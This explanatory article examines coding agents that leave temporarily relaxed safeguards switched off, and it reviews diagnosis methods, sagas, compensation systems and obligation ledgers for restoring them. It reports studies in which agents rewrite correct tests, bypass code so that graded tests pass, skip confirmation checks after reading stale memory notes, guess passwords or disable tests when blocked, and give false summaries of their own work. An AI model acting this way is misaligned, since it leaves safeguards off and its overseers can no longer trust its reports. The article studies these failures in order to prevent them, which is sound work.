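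We can only infer that a permitted relaxation could become an agent's new normal in the same way, because Tian and colleagues' models dealt with separate items and never had to end an exception. Suppose the company allows the payment agent to switch off signature verification while it replays events. The permission lapses when the replay ends, and by then the context window contains many steps in which the agent worked with verification off and nothing went wrong. An agent that copies its earlier treatment of the setting, instead of checking whether the permission still applies, will leave verification off. It might also switch off a second safeguard that the company never mentioned, which is closer to what the experiment measured.

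If the inference is right, a status line should help, such as "signature verification: off, allowed for the replay only, replay finished". In the experiment, stating each item's status worked better than restating the rule in every comparison of the two. The experiment did not include the largest models, and its main tests ran with reasoning off. In a separate test in a simulated telephone company, four models showed the same pattern with reasoning on.

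*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) found that permissions spread from one session to the next. Users told agents to stop asking for confirmation during minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file, and the agents wrote notes for future sessions. Depending on the model, between 69% and 94% of the notes recorded the request as a standing rule. The agents then faced simulated high-stakes tasks, such as a large payment run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without the necessary check in 66% to 81% of runs when it had such a note, and in under 1% when it had no memory of the chores.

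The researchers also gave agents the full transcript of the earlier session instead of the note. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 then skipped the check in 10% to 60% of runs, depending on the model and the set of tasks. A transcript preserves exactly what the user allowed, so a badly worded note can't be the whole explanation. Within a single run, an agent's context window is much like that transcript.

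Another experiment by Liang and colleagues began with legitimate repairs to outdated tests. Agents given notes from those repairs later rewrote correct tests that had detected broken safeguards, including a permission check that gave unknown users administrator rights. On a benchmark whose tests contradict the specification, the notes raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%. They barely affected Claude Fable 5, but among the Sonnet and Opus models, they increased cheating more in the stronger models.

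### When passing tests means finished

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) examined what agents deliver when they can run the tests used to grade their work. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 a working table component for websites, written for the React framework, and asked for a reusable library that did the same in another framework, Angular. They compared the two versions with a suite of 222 tests. The agents had no access to the suite in six of the 18 runs. In the other 12, they could run it and see each test's name and result, but not its code.

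The tests ran against a demo page that was supposed to use the library, so an agent could pass them by writing the behaviour directly into the demo.

| | No access to the tests (6 runs) | Access to the tests (12 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed, out of 222 | 148 to 189 | 221 or 222 in 11 runs, 161 in the other |
| Runs with part of the library missing or unused | 0 | 7 |

GPT-5.5 never used the suite in the run that scored 161. Ma and colleagues confirmed their reading of the code by disabling parts of the libraries. With the library's resizing code disabled, all 29 column-resizing tests still passed in one GPT-5.5 run, but 12 failed in a Claude run whose demo did use the library.

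Half of the 12 runs included an instruction to treat the tests as a development aid and not as the goal. In all three of Claude's runs with that instruction, the demo used the library. GPT-5.5 bypassed its own library in two of its three runs and ignored the test suite in the third. Ma and colleagues judge that neither agent used the tests as instructed.

Claude's use of strict type-checking is directly relevant to the payment case. Claude turned it on in all three runs without the tests, but in only one of its six runs with them. Strict type-checking made no difference to the score. Claude was leaving out a check rather than failing to restore one, and a single task with two agents is too little evidence to tell how common this is. Still, the result is what one would expect if Claude had come to treat the work as done once the tests passed.

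An agent that works from failing tests can also overlook problems that make nothing fail. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents find and update the tests affected by developers' changes to a program. The benchmark has 314 tasks from ten Java projects. Seven combinations of model and harness scored between 45.7% and 49.4% on F1, which penalises both missed tests and wrongly selected ones. The average F1 was 59.9% for tests that now failed, but only 35.8% for tests that still passed but did not check the new behaviour properly.

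The researchers followed one run by OpenAI's Codex in detail. It repaired the failing tests, added a new one, and stopped once everything passed and the tests exercised enough of the changed code. It missed an out-of-date test that couldn't detect a change in formatting because it removed line breaks before comparing text. However, the prompt had allowed agents to stop when the tests passed and coverage was adequate, so the stopping point is weak evidence of what Codex itself considers finished. The low scores on tests that still passed are better evidence, because a disabled signature check doesn't make anything fail either.

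Passing tests may not show that the requested repair works. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) studied 118 repair attempts on 31 tasks by two small open-weight models. The results for each group of tasks add up to 33 attempts in which the agent finished and both required checks passed. In one of these, Qwen3-Coder had to repair a "flush" command in the web framework Django that should have sent waiting text out immediately but did nothing. The model made every write operation flush instead and left the command still doing nothing. The test passed because it checked only that a flush had happened at some point.

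In a separate experiment, Gao had models interpret records of test runs. Their 128 responses included 122 verdicts, all correct, but only 95 responses were right about both the facts and how much the record established. Sixteen misreported the facts, and another 11 claimed more than the record supported. The payment agent could also claim too much if it correctly reported that the tests passed but concluded that the service was ready, because the tests passed with four safeguards off.

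### Agents often keep working after a repair succeeds

Agents often keep working after their code is correct. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved an agent's code after every step and later checked each version against tests that the agent never saw. In their main experiments, a median of 35% to 60% of the steps in successful runs came after the first correct version. Across the settings they analysed, agents used about half or more of these later steps for verification and only 6% to 12% for wrapping up, which includes deleting temporary files and submitting the final response.

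Those agents could not know that their code was already correct. In Goel and colleagues' data, the agent's own tests first passed partway through or at the end of 4,860 SWE-bench Verified runs, and in at least 3,031 of those runs the agent edited files afterward. Many agents therefore have time to restore a safeguard after their tests pass, but spend much of it on the repair instead.

When tests can't pass, agents tend to continue for too long. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added obstacles to otherwise solvable repairs, such as a read-only source folder, and collected 19,371 runs from eight models. Where only outside help could remove the obstacle, agents had gathered enough evidence of this in 98.6% of runs, after seven or eight steps on average. Yet 34.0% continued until they had used up all 80 steps. Giving agents a tool for handing the task to a person cut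 that share to 6.7%.

If agents define "done" as passing the tests, that would explain both why they stop when tests pass and why they keep going when tests can't pass. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation, but their results do rule out a general tendency to stop early.

### When restoring the constraint breaks the result

Another of Gao's cases shows that putting something back can undo a repair. Qwen3-Coder was fixing a fault in how Django sorts certain database records by their identifying key. Its repair passed the required checks but deleted a line that a different, documented sorting rule depended on. Gao then tested several versions of the code.

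| Version | The sorting the agent had to fix | The other sorting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | Fails | Works |
| The agent's repair | Works | Fails |
| The repair with the deleted line put back | Fails | Works |
| The deleted line put back, with a narrower repair | Works | Works |

If a reminder had prompted the agent to put the line back, the repair would have broken again unless the agent also found the narrower solution. The line was ordinary program logic, not a safeguard, but restoring a disabled type-check can break a repair in the same way.

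Suppose the payment agent turns the type-check back on and the build fails. The repair may contain a real error, which the agent should fix, or the code may be correct but written in a way the checker can't verify. *AgenticTyper* (2026), a system for adding type information to old software, handles both cases. When its agents can't resolve an error without changing how the program behaves, they suppress that one error with a comment, so the check can stay on for the rest of the code. They mark actual bugs for a person to review.

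Signature verification creates a different conflict. Once verification is back on, the service will reject the hand-made events, so any test that replays them will fail even if the repair is correct. The agent has to sign those events before replaying them. The firewall port creates no conflict, because the repair doesn't need it open after debugging ends. If the agent left the port open along with everything else, a conflict can't explain all four omissions.

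### Telling the explanations apart

To diagnose a missed restoration, an investigator needs the run's log, a copy of the system and a way to restart the agent from a chosen step. The investigator should run all the tests below on isolated copies.

At the end of the original conversation, before the agent can reread any files, the investigator first asks it: "List every setting, check or permission you changed, and say whether you meant each change to last." The question does not name the port or suggest that anything is wrong. If the agent lists the port as temporary, it still has the information but failed to act on it. TriggerBench's recall questions have the same purpose. If the agent describes the change as part of the repair, it probably never saw the change as temporary. If it omits the port, compaction may have removed the information, or the agent may never have considered opening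 the port worth reporting.

Next, the investigator restarts the agent just before its final message and adds a cue: "Before you finish, put back anything you changed temporarily." To help interpret the result, the investigator also runs two comparisons. In one, the investigator tells the agent only to continue until the work is complete, which gives it more time without mentioning settings. In the other, the investigator states the constraint's status, for example that signature verification was on at the start and must be on at the end.

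Models vary from run to run, so one replay of each version is not enough. Suppose the agent restores the constraint in 2 of 20 replays without the cue and 10 of 20 with it. If the cue made no difference, a gap that large would arise less than 2% of the time. Each comparison should change only one thing, as in Tian and colleagues' experiments.

In the remaining test, the investigator removes the obstacle to restoring the constraint by correcting the type errors in the copy, signing the test events, or giving the agent permission to delete the firewall rule. This replay should start after the agent relaxes the constraint but before it discovers that restoring it causes a problem. Otherwise the context window will still contain the failed attempt, and the agent may not try again. The investigator then compares the result with an unaltered replay from the same step. Repeating the test with the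 cue added can reveal an agent that forgot to restore the constraint and would also have faced a conflict if it had tried.

| Result | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|
| When asked, the agent calls the change part of the repair | It never saw the change as temporary |
| It restores the constraint when told only to continue | It stopped because its tests had passed |
| It needs the cue about temporary changes | It forgot |
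| It ignores that cue but responds to the constraint's status | It never saw the change as temporary |
| It restores the constraint unprompted once this costs nothing | Restoring it would have broken the result |
| It needs both the cue and a costless restoration | It forgot, and restoring would also have broken the result |

None of these results is conclusive. An agent that never saw the change as temporary may reconsider when it reads the cue, and will then appear to have forgotten. An instruction to continue may prompt a general review of the work. The investigator can check for a conflict more directly by reinstating each constraint by hand and rerunning the tests. If the tests fail, the result depends on the relaxation, whether or not the agent remembered it.

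Passing tests are weaker evidence. Goel and colleagues removed blocks of code whenever the agents' own tests and the projects' existing tests still passed without them, but about 11% of the resulting patches failed the benchmark's tests. They also warn that undoing changes one at a time can mislead when two changes depend on each other, so the investigator should finish by reinstating all the constraints together.

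### Why an agent's own account is weak evidence

Asking the agent at the end is the easiest of these tests and the least reliable. In one of Ma and colleagues' runs, GPT-5.5 reported that it had implemented the table library, including its sorting, selection and resizing parts, but the code it delivered was a single 1,758-line file with no library in it. One of Tian and colleagues' models deleted a file that was still under a legal hold, then stated in its summary that it had found no legal hold conflicts. An agent that has come to treat a relaxation as normal could describe it just as confidently.

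Agents' accounts of their own work can also be incomplete without being false. When Goel and colleagues asked models to justify every part of their own changes and remove what they couldn't justify, the models identified only 35.5% of the unneeded code. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, agents named the obstacle in nearly all their requests for help, but in 35.7% of the requests they did not fully describe their own progress, including what they had verified.

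Gross mismatches between agents' descriptions and their code seem uncommon in everyday work. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found highly inconsistent descriptions in 1.7% of agents' proposed code changes. But a description can match the code and still omit one open port. An agent's notes from when it made the change are better evidence of its intention than an explanation written after the tests have passed, which may be a reconstruction. Either way, the investigator should use the agent's list to decide where to look and then inspect the settings.

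### What the diagnosis changes

A reminder can be enough for an agent that forgot to close the port. An agent that regards the disabled type-check as part of its repair may not think a reminder about temporary changes applies to it, so the reminder has to name the check and the state it should be in. If the agent stopped because the tests passed, the company can add tests that check whether the safeguards have been restored.

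A reminder does not help an agent whose repair works only with the type-check off. The agent can obey and break the build, ignore the reminder, or turn the check on and suppress every error it reports. It needs time to correct the repair, or an acceptable way to report that it can't finish. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the second option also matters for safety. In 3.89% of runs, agents had enough evidence to stop but still tried something unsafe, such as guessing a password or disabling a test. That share fell to 0.68% when agents could hand a blocked task to a person.

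## Relaxing a constraint so that it restores itself

A reminder to restore a constraint helps only if the agent acts on it. Often the agent can get past an obstacle without relaxing the constraint, or can relax it so that it is restored automatically.

### Avoiding or narrowing the relaxation

At step 18, the payment agent could have signed its hand-made events with a test key instead of switching off signature verification. It could also have started a second copy of the service, connected to a test database, and switched off verification only in that copy. Either way, the live service would have kept rejecting unsigned events, and the agent would have had nothing to restore.

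If an agent makes a repair in a copy of the project and then copies the whole folder over the live one, it also copies the relaxed configuration file. It should transfer only the files that belong to the repair. The copy also needs its own passwords and keys, because the agent could change live data if it used the live ones.

If a copy is impractical, the agent may be able to limit the relaxation to one command. Commenting out the type-check in the build file affects every later build. Many build tools have an option that skips a check once, and the next build runs it as usual. The agent could connect the debugger through an encrypted tunnel over a connection the company already allows. The firewall doesn't change, and the tunnel closes when the session ends.

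A relaxation that ends by itself can still leave the agent with work to do, as the foreign-key setting did with its unchecked rows.

### Cleanup blocks

Programming languages have a construct for actions that must happen however a piece of work ends. In Python it is called try/finally. With invented function names, the replay of payment events would look like this:

```python
old = get_setting("verify_signatures")
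try:
    set_setting("verify_signatures", False)
    replay_events()
finally:
    set_setting("verify_signatures", old)
```

The last line runs whether the replay succeeds or stops with an error. It restores the value the program saved at the start, rather than always turning verification on.

An agent gets this protection only if the relaxation, the work and the restoration are all in one program. If it switches verification off with one tool call and plans to switch it on with another, no cleanup block covers the steps in between. A replay fits easily into one script because the model has no decisions to make partway through, but debugging doesn't, because the agent chooses each command after reading the result of the last. For debugging, the harness can put the whole run inside its own cleanup block. The harness then opens the port when the agent asks and closes it when the run ends, even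 if the agent's final message never mentions the port.

A cleanup block can't run if its process no longer exists. The operating system may kill a program outright when memory runs out, and a power failure has the same effect. In Python, even the ordinary termination signal ends the process without running the block, unless the programmer has added code to catch the signal. A harness that kills slow commands could therefore leave verification off.

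Writing in 2026 about database workflows, Stonebraker, Zhou and colleagues argue that many developers can write cleanup logic of this kind, but few can write it so that it handles a server crash correctly. They recommend durable execution, which records a program's progress so that it can resume after a crash and complete the remaining steps, including cleanup. Two of them work for DBOS, a company that sells durable execution software. Even with durable execution, the constraint stays off until something restarts the program.

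### Permissions that expire

An expiring permission ends whether or not the agent's process is still running. Some cloud platforms can open a port for a fixed period and then close it. On platforms that can't, a scheduled job on another machine can delete the firewall rule. The agent should still close the port as soon as it finishes debugging, with the expiry as a backup.

| Relaxation | How to avoid or limit it | If the process is killed |
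|---|---|---|
| Foreign-key checks off | Import customers before payments, or change the setting for one session only | The setting lapses, but rows already saved stay unchecked |
| Signature verification off | Sign the test events, or use a separate copy of the service | The live service is unaffected; with a cleanup block on the live service, verification stays off |
| Type-check off | Skip it for one build command | The next build runs it |
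| Firewall port open | Use a tunnel, or set the rule to expire | The tunnel closes at once, the rule at its expiry time |

The difficulty is choosing when the relaxation should expire. If the port closes while the agent is still debugging, the connection drops and the agent can see that something has changed. An expiry in the middle of a replay does more damage, because the service would accept the first events and refuse the rest, leaving the database with only some of the events. The permission should therefore last for the whole batch, or the replay should be safe to repeat.

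Agents may not cope well with such an interruption. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) saved agents' work partway through software repairs and continued from that point twice, once undisturbed and once after a change. It tested 17 combinations of model and software on 120 scenarios. In ten scenarios, a tool, session or authorisation changed so that earlier calls no longer worked. No combination succeeded in both continuations of any of these ten.

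The result doesn't isolate the effect of expiry, because an agent also scored zero if it failed the undisturbed version. The agent failed that version in both of the such scenarios that Huang and colleagues describe in detail. Still, it would be sensible to tell the agent the expiry time when it receives the permission, warn it shortly beforehand, and let it request an extension. Otherwise, it may reopen the port by another route that has no expiry.

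### The saga pattern

If a relaxation outlasts the command that made it and has no expiry, something has to reverse it. Database researchers developed a standard way to organise such reversals in the 1980s. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed writing a long transaction as a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga. Other users' transactions can run between these steps, so the long transaction doesn't tie up the database and delay shorter ones. If a saga stops partway, the database runs compensating transactions "to amend a partial execution".

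Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, write each step as Tᵢ and its compensating action as Cᵢ. If step Tⱼ fails, the system runs

Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁

and so undoes the most recent completed step first. An agent that has booked a flight and a hotel but can't get a train would cancel the hotel, then the flight. The reversal need not be perfect, since cancelling the flight may incur a fee.

The saga pattern has to change before it can restore constraints after a successful run. *Accompanist* (2026), which describes software for running programs across several machines, states the guarantee that either every step eventually succeeds or one fails and the system rolls back all of them. The payment run succeeded, so an ordinary saga would have kept all its steps, including the four relaxations. If the run had failed, the saga would have reversed the relaxations, but it would also have undone every other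 step.

To fix this, the system has to reverse relaxations whether or not the task succeeds, but reverse the work they make possible only if the task fails. Suppose the agent turns off foreign-key checks (R₁), imports data (W₁), opens the port (R₂), then debugs and repairs the service (W₂). If the task succeeds, the system reverses R₁ and R₂ but keeps W₁ and W₂.

| Outcome | What the system does next |
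|---|---|
| The repair succeeds | Close the port, turn the checks on |
| The repair fails | Undo any partial repair, close the port, delete the imported rows, turn the checks on |

In the second case, the system has to delete the rows before it turns the checks back on, because with the checks on, the database may block the deletion of an imported customer that a payment still refers to.

The first case reverses early steps, such as disabling the type-check, while keeping later ones that may depend on them, a problem that an ordinary saga doesn't have. The modified saga should therefore count the task as successful only if the restorations work and the requested tests still pass afterwards.

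An exact inverse may not be enough either. *Revisable by Design* (2026) calls an action reversible if another action, performed immediately afterwards, returns the outside world to its previous state. Turning off foreign-key checks meets that definition, because turning them straight back on undoes it. But the agent imports data before turning them back on, so the compensating action for step 12 has to include the search for payments that belong to no customer.

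### Agent systems that undo their actions

SagaLLM was an early attempt to apply sagas to language models. It stores each operation's inputs, outputs, reasoning and compensating action outside the agents' context, along with the dependencies between operations. If a booking fails when planning a trip, the system cancels the earlier bookings and replans the affected part. Separate validation agents check the plan.

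One of Chang and Geng's tests, from March 2025, shows why they kept this information outside the conversation. Claude 3.7 had to reschedule a family's Thanksgiving dinner after a flight delay. Its new plan left the oven unattended, allowed 30 minutes for an hour's drive, and moved dinner from 6:00 to 6:30, all of which the original instructions ruled out. But the test involved only planning, so the agent had no real actions to undo.

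*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) leaves less of the recovery to the model. Its software sits between an agent and its tools and records every call in a permanent log. When a call fails, the software retries it if the fault seems temporary, then looks for an alternative. If neither works, it reverses all the completed calls, latest first, and tells the agent what happened by adding a report to its context.

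On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, an ordinary agent succeeded in 82% of airline tasks, 90% of retail tasks and 45% of telecom tasks. With RAC, the figures were 97%, 100% and 99%. SagaLLM did about as well as RAC. Perera and colleagues then added three problems with failures that the instructions didn't mention. The table shows how many of three runs succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

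| Problem | Ordinary agent | Agent told how to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine breaks down temporarily | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| A machine breaks down for good | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| The last of three flight bookings fails | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The flight problem tests compensation most directly, because the agent has to cancel the first two bookings. When Perera and colleagues repeated it with GPT-5.4, none of the four systems succeeded in any run. With that model, the ordinary agent also handled the permanent breakdown in all three runs, so part of RAC's advantage disappeared. The comparison with SagaLLM is also weakened because SagaLLM's published code didn't run and they had to rebuild parts of it.

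RAC reverses actions only after an error, so it would leave the payment agent's port open after a successful repair. If it can't recover from an error, it reverses every action, because it can't keep some and undo others.

STRATUS, a system for repairing cloud services (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to what restoration needs because it also checks the service after an attempt that seems to have worked. It divides the job among agents that detect a fault, diagnose it, attempt a repair and, if necessary, undo the attempt. Before each change, the system saves the affected component's state on a stack, a list from which it removes the newest entry first. An attempt can contain at most 20 commands. The system either rejects an action it can't undo or turns it into one it can, for example by moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

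Undoing failed attempts made later ones much more likely to succeed. With GPT-4o, STRATUS repaired 9 of 13 simulated faults when it could undo and retry, 3 when it could retry but not undo, and 2 when it had a single attempt. The test was small and the model is old, but the effect is plausible because a failed repair can leave a system harder to fix.

After each attempt, STRATUS calculates a severity score,

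μ = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

where A is the number of alerts, V the number of broken service guarantees, L the number of unhealthy machines, and each w a positive weight. It keeps the changes if the service hasn't crashed and μ is no higher than before. A disabled signature check triggers no alert and breaks no machine, so STRATUS would keep it.

Adding a penalty for each relaxed constraint would not reliably solve this. Suppose a repair lowers the severity from 15 to 11, and the penalty for leaving a port open adds 3. The total of 14 is still below 15, so the system would keep the repair with the port open. Restoration has to be a separate condition that no improvement elsewhere can outweigh.

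### Who writes the compensating action

The agent's developer can list RAC's compensating actions, a tool's maker can name the reversing tool in the tool's description, or the model can work out the actions itself. On the two machine-breakdown problems, RAC succeeded in every run whether a person or the model supplied the actions. This is weak evidence that models are good enough at supplying them, because a model has little to work out when tools have matching names, such as one to book a flight and one to cancel it.

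Coding agents do much of their work through one tool, the shell, which can run almost any command. No single action can reverse all these commands, and a developer can't list them all in advance. The model can propose a reversal for a command nobody foresaw, but it may invent one that doesn't work or give it the wrong inputs, a risk that Perera and colleagues point out in SagaLLM.

A developer's version is predictable, and people can test it before any agent uses it. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) had people write down how each tool's effects can be reversed, so that others could inspect the assumptions. Their software ignores entries drafted by a model until those entries are approved. The researchers caution that entries written by hand can still be wrong.

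A company's developers can write and test a restoring action for each important safeguard, because there are a limited number of them. For other constraints, the model can propose a restoring action before it makes a change. In both cases, the harness should read and save the original value itself, because the model may reproduce it incorrectly.

RAC treats actions with no known reversal as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues argue that raising an error for every such action would disrupt normal work, because even printing text has no reversing action. But under this rule, RAC would ignore an open port if it found no action to close the port.

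POLAR takes the opposite approach, scoring each sequence of actions by its least reversible step and blocking those that score below 0.80. In the τ²-bench tests, this raised average task scores in 8 of 18 combinations of model and task type, and mostly lowered them in the others. For Qwen3.5-27B on retail tasks, the score fell from 0.383 to 0.173. These scores measure task completion, so they can't show how much harm the blocking prevented.

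*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a compromise in which an action that can't be compensated needs explicit authorisation. Applying this requirement to the relaxation of constraints should cause less disruption than in POLAR's tests, because an agent relaxes constraints far less often than it calls tools.

### How a restoration can do harm

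Restoring a constraint can set it to the wrong value. Suppose one script turns foreign-key checks off for a long import and calls a second script that does the same for a single table. If the second script finishes by setting the checks back to the default, "on", the rest of the long import may fail. If it restores the value it found, the checks stay off until the first script finishes. MySQL's export tool, mysqldump, avoids the mistake by writing files that save the current setting before changing it and restore it at the end.

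Even restoring the original value can be wrong if someone else has changed the setting in the meantime. Suppose a colleague notices the open debugging port at step 45 and restricts it to the office address instead of closing it, because the support team now needs it. If the agent puts back the original rule at step 60, it locks the support team out. Before restoring a setting, the agent should check that the current value is still the one it set. If it isn't, the agent should leave the setting alone and report the difference. It should also restore only the line it changed, since replacing the whole file with an old copy would erase other people's edits.

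STRATUS lets only one of its agents make changes at a time, so that they don't interfere with one another. A person or a program outside STRATUS can still change the same service.

The usual tests may not reveal that an agent has removed someone else's work. In a *SWE-Shift* scenario, an agent was repairing Django when a collaborator added a method that controls when certain database changes may cancel each other out. The agent first used the method, then removed it while finishing the repair. All 39 original tests passed, and only a separate check for the collaborator's work detected the removal.

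An agent can also lose the authority to restore what it changed. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, treats any compensating action as a new operation that needs its own authorisation. This protects against harmful reversals, but if the agent's permission to edit the firewall expires before the agent closes a port it opened, it can no longer close the port, and the expiry prolongs the danger it was meant to limit. The simplest solution is to put the time limit on the open port. If the limit has to be on the agent's permission, the agent should keep the narrower right to close the port.

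Researchers have barely tested this situation. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27. None of the works measured how well an agent could undo a tool's effects after its authority had lapsed.

Sometimes the agent doesn't know whether there is anything to reverse. If the request to open the port ends in an error, the cloud service may still have opened it and failed only to send the reply. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that an error like this doesn't prove an action had no effect. The agent should therefore record how to close the port before trying to open it, and the closing command should be safe to run on a port that is already closed.

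Some effects can't be reversed. If the live service accepted a forged payment while verification was off and the company shipped the goods, turning verification back on won't recover them. The company has to go through the payments from that period and deal with each forged one.

Other parts of the system can also be wrong after a compensating action succeeds. In another *SWE-Shift* scenario, an agent was repairing Astropy, an astronomy library, when a cancellation arrived. A related operation had already taken effect in an outside system. The agent ran the compensating action, then reread the outside system's record and saw the operation marked as compensated. The evaluator confirmed this, but the agent still failed the checks on the task and on its workspace, the files it was working on.

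In a similar scenario with Bytes, a library for handling binary data, the agent compensated for the outside effect, confirmed it, and finished without editing any code. The evaluator reported that changes outside the permitted part of the code, possibly from the cancelled work, were still there. The agent had relied on a record that covered only the outside system. In the payment case, the firewall's record would likewise show that the port was closed, but not what a stranger had done through the debugger while the port was open.

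## Keeping a ledger of what must be restored

A relaxed constraint can be restored automatically only if a single program or time limit covers the whole relaxation. The payment agent comments out the type-check at step 25 and needs it off until the repair compiles, many commands later, so nothing will put the line back automatically. For changes like this, the agent or its harness has to keep an obligation ledger, which lists each constraint the agent has relaxed, how to restore it, and whether it has been restored.

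Many coding agents already keep a to-do list, but it is a poor substitute for a ledger of constraints to restore. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reproduces the instructions for one such list. The harness shows the list to the model before every turn. The model marks each task completed when it considers the task done, and the instructions require no evidence. The model also has to resend the complete list at every update, so it could lose a task by leaving it out.

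### What an entry contains

A usable entry has six parts: what changed, its original value, why the agent changed it, the event that makes restoration due, the command that restores it, and the proof that the restoration worked. This is the entry for signature verification, with an invented file name:

```
changed:   verify_signatures in payments.conf, now false
original:  true
why:       replay hand-made payment events
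due:       the replay script ends
restore:   set verify_signatures to true, reload the service
proof:     the service refuses an unsigned event
           and accepts a signed one
status:    open
```

The other three entries look like this:

| | Foreign-key checks | Type-check | Firewall port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Off in the import session | Line commented out in the build file | Rule "debug-temp" opens the port to every address |
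| Original | On | The exact text of the line | No rule for this port |
| Why | Import tables in any order | The half-finished repair fails the check | Attach a debugger |
| Due | The import ends | The repair is complete | The debugger detaches |
| Restore | Set the saved value in the same session | Put the line back | Delete the rule "debug-temp" |
| Proof | A search finds no payment without a customer | A full build runs the check and passes, then the requested tests pass | The list of rules matches the original, and an outside connection fails |

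The agent will see each due event in the output of a command, which makes it a better cue than "when the task is finished". The end of the run should be a second due event for every entry, in case the agent misses the first.

Some proofs can succeed for the wrong reason. Once the debugger has stopped, nothing is listening on its port, so an outside connection fails even if the firewall is still open. The agent also has to read the firewall rules. A crashed payment service accepts no events, signed or unsigned, so the proof for signature verification includes a signed event that the service should accept.

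An entry may also need to state who can cancel it. *Beyond Corrected Memory* (2026), which covers obligations in multi-agent systems, records who is responsible for each obligation, who may resolve it, when it is due and what counts as resolving it. In the payment case, the company could decide to keep the port open for its support team, and the agent would then close the entry as waived. A remark in a log file that the port is "fine as it is" should not cancel the entry.

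### Recording before acting

The agent or harness should write the entry before making the change, while it can still read the original value. If the harness crashes after writing the entry but before opening the port, the ledger lists a change that never happened, which a check of the firewall will show. If it crashes after opening the port but before writing the entry, the port is left open with no record that it needs to be closed. Databases use the same order, called write-ahead logging, to recover from crashes.

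The agent can't record some details before it makes a change, because they don't exist yet. For example, a cloud service may assign a firewall rule's identifier only when it creates the rule. The agent can still choose a name for the rule, such as "debug-temp", and record that in the entry beforehand. After the command runs, the harness can add the identifier and confirm that the port opened.

The ledger belongs outside the context window, in a file or database that the harness controls, where compaction can't drop an entry. It also survives a crash there, and the next agent or a person can read it. If the company later asks an agent to add refunds, that agent would learn from the ledger that signature verification is off by mistake.

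The ledger file should not be in the project folder, because the agent could delete it as clutter or publish it with the code. It also should not contain passwords. If an original value is secret, its entry should point to a protected copy.

### A simulated week of delayed tasks

Liu and Gabriel tested whether a ledger helps agents act on time. Their benchmark, PM-Bench, came out in July 2026 and adapts *Virtual Week*, a board game that psychologists use to study prospective memory. PM-Bench simulates seven days in 80 steps. At each step, the agent reads a short scene, such as making breakfast, and chooses one of three ways to continue it. It must also select any actions that are due from a separate menu, which mixes real tasks with distractors.

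The week has 83 tasks, of which 81 count towards the score because the user cancels two. Some are due at a certain time and others when something happens. The agent has to ask to see the clock and ten other sources of information, such as email and a delivery tracker. Seven tasks come up on one day and are due on a later one.

PM-Bench calculates the score, F1, as follows:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

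Here TP is the number of due actions the agent selected, FP the number of actions it selected that were not due, and FN the number of due actions it missed. Suppose three tasks are due. An agent that does two of them and nothing else scores 4/(4 + 0 + 1), or 80%. An agent that does all three, plus five tasks that are not due, scores 6/(6 + 5 + 0), or about 55%. PM-Bench adds up the three counts over the whole week before calculating F1. A late action counts against the agent twice, as a miss when it was due and as an unnecessary action when the agent performs it.

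Liu and Gabriel tested eight set-ups on the same eight models. In the ledger set-up, the model kept a list of tasks, with the time or cue for each and its status, and rewrote the list at every step. Three set-ups used periodic prompts that suggested sources worth checking but did not reveal which tasks were due. The model could turn these prompts on or off in one set-up, and they came automatically in the other two. The last three set-ups used three specialist agents that proposed actions.

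| Set-up | Average F1 | Actions not due, all eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 60.0% | 199 |
| To-do ledger | 62.8% | 134 |
| Optional periodic prompt | 65.1% | 178 |
| Automatic prompt every 60 simulated minutes | 56.6% | 422 |
| Automatic prompt every 30 simulated minutes | 57.8% | 489 |
| Specialists with a coordinator | 45.2% | 273 |
| Specialists, majority vote | 37.2% | 655 |
| Specialists, unanimous vote | 35.3% | 279 |

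The paper's abstract gives 65.1% as the score of a GPT-5.4 agent, but in the results it is the average over all eight models. GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% with the optional prompt and 72.5% without it.

The optional prompt's lead over the ledger also depends on one small model, Qwen3-8B, whose score rose from 42.0% to 71.9% with the prompt. Averaged over the other seven models, the ledger scores 65.0%, the optional prompt 64.1% and the plain agent 62.6%. Each model ran the same week once per set-up, so differences this small could easily be chance. It is a firmer result that the ledger had the fewest unnecessary actions of any set-up, about a third fewer than the plain agent.

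The ledger raised the scores of six models but lowered those of GPT-5.3-Codex and Mistral Large, which had the two best scores without it. On tasks announced on an earlier day, the agent with the ledger completed 37.5% on time, compared with 44.6% for the plain agent. The ledger's design may partly explain these drops. The instructions limited it to the five most urgent items and had the model identify each task by its current menu number. PM-Bench reshuffles those numbers every day, so an entry carried over from Monday could point to a different action on Tuesday. An entry in a restoration ledger should therefore use a name that won't change, such as the full path of a configuration file instead of a line number.

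Keeping a ledger did not make agents look for hidden information. Agents with a ledger completed 45.3% of the tasks that required checking the clock, compared with 46.4% for the plain agent. Automatic prompts every 30 minutes raised the completion rate to 60.4% but also led to far more unnecessary actions. The payment agent has the same problem with the firewall, because it learns the state of the port only if it checks. The event that makes a restoration due should therefore be one the agent will see anyway or one the harness watches for.

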